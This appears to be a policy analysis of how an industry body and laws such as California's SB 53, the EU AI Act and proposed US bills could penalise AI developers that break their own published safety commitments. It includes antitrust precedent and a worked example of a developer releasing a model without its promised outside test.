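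Harold Silver, the plaintiff in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), ran two Texas securities firms that were not members of the exchange. They depended on private telephone lines to member firms for prices and trades. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines, and refused to tell Silver why or give him a hearing. The Supreme Court said that such a collective refusal to deal would be illegal in itself unless something in the law justified it. Federal securities law gave the exchange a duty to regulate its members, but that duty did not excuse a decision made without notice, reasons or a hearing.

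*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985) concerned a cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that bought goods together. It expelled Pacific, also without notice or a hearing, and said that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific believed the real reason was that it competed with the cooperative by selling wholesale. The Court declined to presume the expulsion illegal. That presumption would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something Pacific needed to compete.

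The Court also said in *Northwest* that whether an expulsion is an illegal boycott does not depend on whether the member got a fair hearing. Procedure had mattered in *Silver* because the exchange was expected to regulate fairly under the law it invoked for protection. A voluntary AI body has no such law to rely on, but giving a developer notice, written reasons and neutral judges would still help the body show that it expelled the developer over safety and not to remove a competitor.

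An AI body would therefore be fairly safe if membership brought little more than prestige. The risk would grow if customers, cloud companies or the government began to require its certificate, because an expelled developer could then argue that it had lost something it needed to compete. The three companies planning the Standards Authority also have far more market power than a group of stationers. A penalty heavy enough to work is also more likely to be challenged in court, which is another reason to back it with government supervision.

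Authorities have given AI developers little specific guidance on how far they may discipline one another. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them at the time. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anticompetitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), but sharing information is very different from expelling a member.

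An older statute may be more useful. Since 2004, federal law has said that courts must judge standards organisations under the rule of reason when they develop standards or check products against them, and has let these organisations limit the damages they might owe. To qualify, an organisation must be open and balanced and must offer due process and appeals. A body in which only three competing developers had a vote would struggle to qualify. The law also does not protect member companies in the same way.

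The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach. An agreement on standards is normally safe if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is fair. A voluntary testing standard fits those conditions well, but a body that punishes its members for ignoring the standard fits them less well, so it would have to show that the benefits outweighed any harm to competition.

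### When the law can punish a broken promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They looked at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

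Short and Toffel's finding about threats doesn't necessarily contradict DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which an industry body gets stricter because the government might step in. The model concerns a threat to the whole industry, whereas Short and Toffel studied individual plants. A company that makes a promise only to escape a penalty may do just enough to satisfy the inspector. The plants that regulators watched may also have differed from the rest in ways the study couldn't fully correct for.

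American AI developers made their pledges with very little surveillance of this kind. Short and Toffel's results suggest that regular inspections would do more good than another round of pledges. They also give regulators a reason not to rely on self-regulation by developers that have already missed their own deadlines.

Some laws and bills would punish a developer for breaking its own published commitments, while others would mainly enforce rules set by the government.

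| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Would it punish breaking one's own published commitments? | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Yes | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission able to impose fines since August | Indirectly | Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restrict sales |
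| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee; since revised | Yes | Seek up to $1 million per violation per day; suspend a model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Not mainly; it relies on approval before release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not mainly; it relies on government standards | Block a release |
| Amodei's proposal | An outline | Not mainly; it relies on legal duties | Block risky training |

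The simplest rule is California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

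SB 53 could also give the White House accord some legal backing without new legislation. If a signatory copied the accord's promises into its published framework, breaking them would probably violate California law. The White House task force could ask all six signatories to do this.

A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, so a developer could weaken a commitment and then act on the weaker version. It would at least have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

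The July version of the FRONTIER Act deals with this problem by setting federal minimum requirements for frameworks. Each large developer would also need an annual audit in which an outsider certifies that the company follows its own framework, according to FAI, a technology think tank. An earlier draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the July version raised it to $1 million per violation per day.

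The July text would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could get an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This procedure would avoid the delays of the Alpine case.

That version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier safety. In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the revised FRONTIER Act and the other two bills would all leave stronger state laws in place. They described FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

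Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would make many pledges about testing unnecessary, because a developer that skipped the approval process could not lawfully release the model.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Companies would also have to adopt safety frameworks and would face civil penalties for violations. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

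Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators already inside the companies could easily check this waiting period, which would otherwise be very hard to verify.

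The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking the code, but the signatory has to prove that it met the Act's requirements in some other way. The Commission also takes commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. Refusing to sign therefore gains a developer much less than leaving a purely voluntary body would.

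### A model released without its promised test

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue belongs to a body that follows the rules above. It has paid a deposit of 2.5 percent of its revenue, or $250 million, and has promised a 30-day outside test before every major release. A rival is about to launch a better model, so the developer skips the test and earns an extra $200 million by releasing early.

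| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model, and the public register contains no test summary |
| 1 | The assigned evaluator reports that it never received access |
| 2 | The body asks the developer to explain within five working days |
| 9 | The developer replies that the model is only a minor update |
| 16 | The panel examines the training records and finds a substantial modification |
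| 18 | The panel publishes its decision, orders the test, moves the deposit into a protected account and informs regulators |
| 20 | The developer resigns, but the case and the deposit stay with the body |
| 48 | The evaluator finishes the test |

A breach is easy to detect because it consists of a missing document. The panel needs to show only that the developer released the model without the test, not that the model is dangerous. The developer's best defence would be that the evaluator was late. In that case, the rules should let the developer ask for a different evaluator, but not release the model untested.

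Under the deterrence formula, the penalty has to be at least $234 million if the body detects 95 percent of such breaches and punishes 90 percent of those it detects. The $250 million deposit is enough, and makes the expected loss from a breach about $214 million. If the panel punished only half the breaches it found, the deposit would have to be about $421 million.

A single SB 53 penalty of $1 million would hardly matter to this developer. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach $48 million by the end of the test if the authorities treated the breach as one continuing violation. The EU's maximum fine of $300 million would be enough, but the Commission may well fine a first offender much less.

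The financial penalty doesn't protect anyone from the model between day 0 and day 48. The membership contract should therefore require the developer to withdraw an untested model when the panel orders it to, and should let the body ask a court to enforce the order. FRONTIER's emergency powers might not help, because a missing test doesn't prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the body would need proof of the test beforehand.

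### Cost, secrecy and capture

Checking would probably take a small share of the largest developers' AI spending, though developers may object to the expense. As a rough comparison, INPO spends about $5 million a year per member on overseeing nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Even if AI oversight cost ten times as much as INPO, it would take about 1.5 percent of that spending. Delay is likely to cost more than the auditors, judging by the $200 million in the example. An evaluator could reduce the delay by starting while the developer runs its own tests. A delay also costs a developer less if its rivals have to wait too, which is a good argument for making the test compulsory.

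The objection about secrecy is more serious. One critic of the earlier federal draft told the Washington Examiner that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact what they publish, while the verification organisation could see everything. Evaluators could also work on the developer's own computers, so that no copy of the model left the building. Leaks would still be possible, because each extra person with access could steal or repeat something. But checking whether a developer keeps its promises requires accepting some of this risk, as companies already do when they give financial auditors access to their accounts.

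The third objection is that the industry will end up controlling its supervisors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Developers are trying to influence the rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined it provision by provision. Experts also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, now works at OpenAI. Neither move suggests impropriety, but a panel would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

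A two-year ban on panel members joining a developer they have judged would help prevent capture, though the body would have to pay them enough to accept it. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the industry. Publishing decisions would let outsiders check for favouritism. Leaving the rules to the companies would not avoid capture either, because they would control the supervisor from the start.
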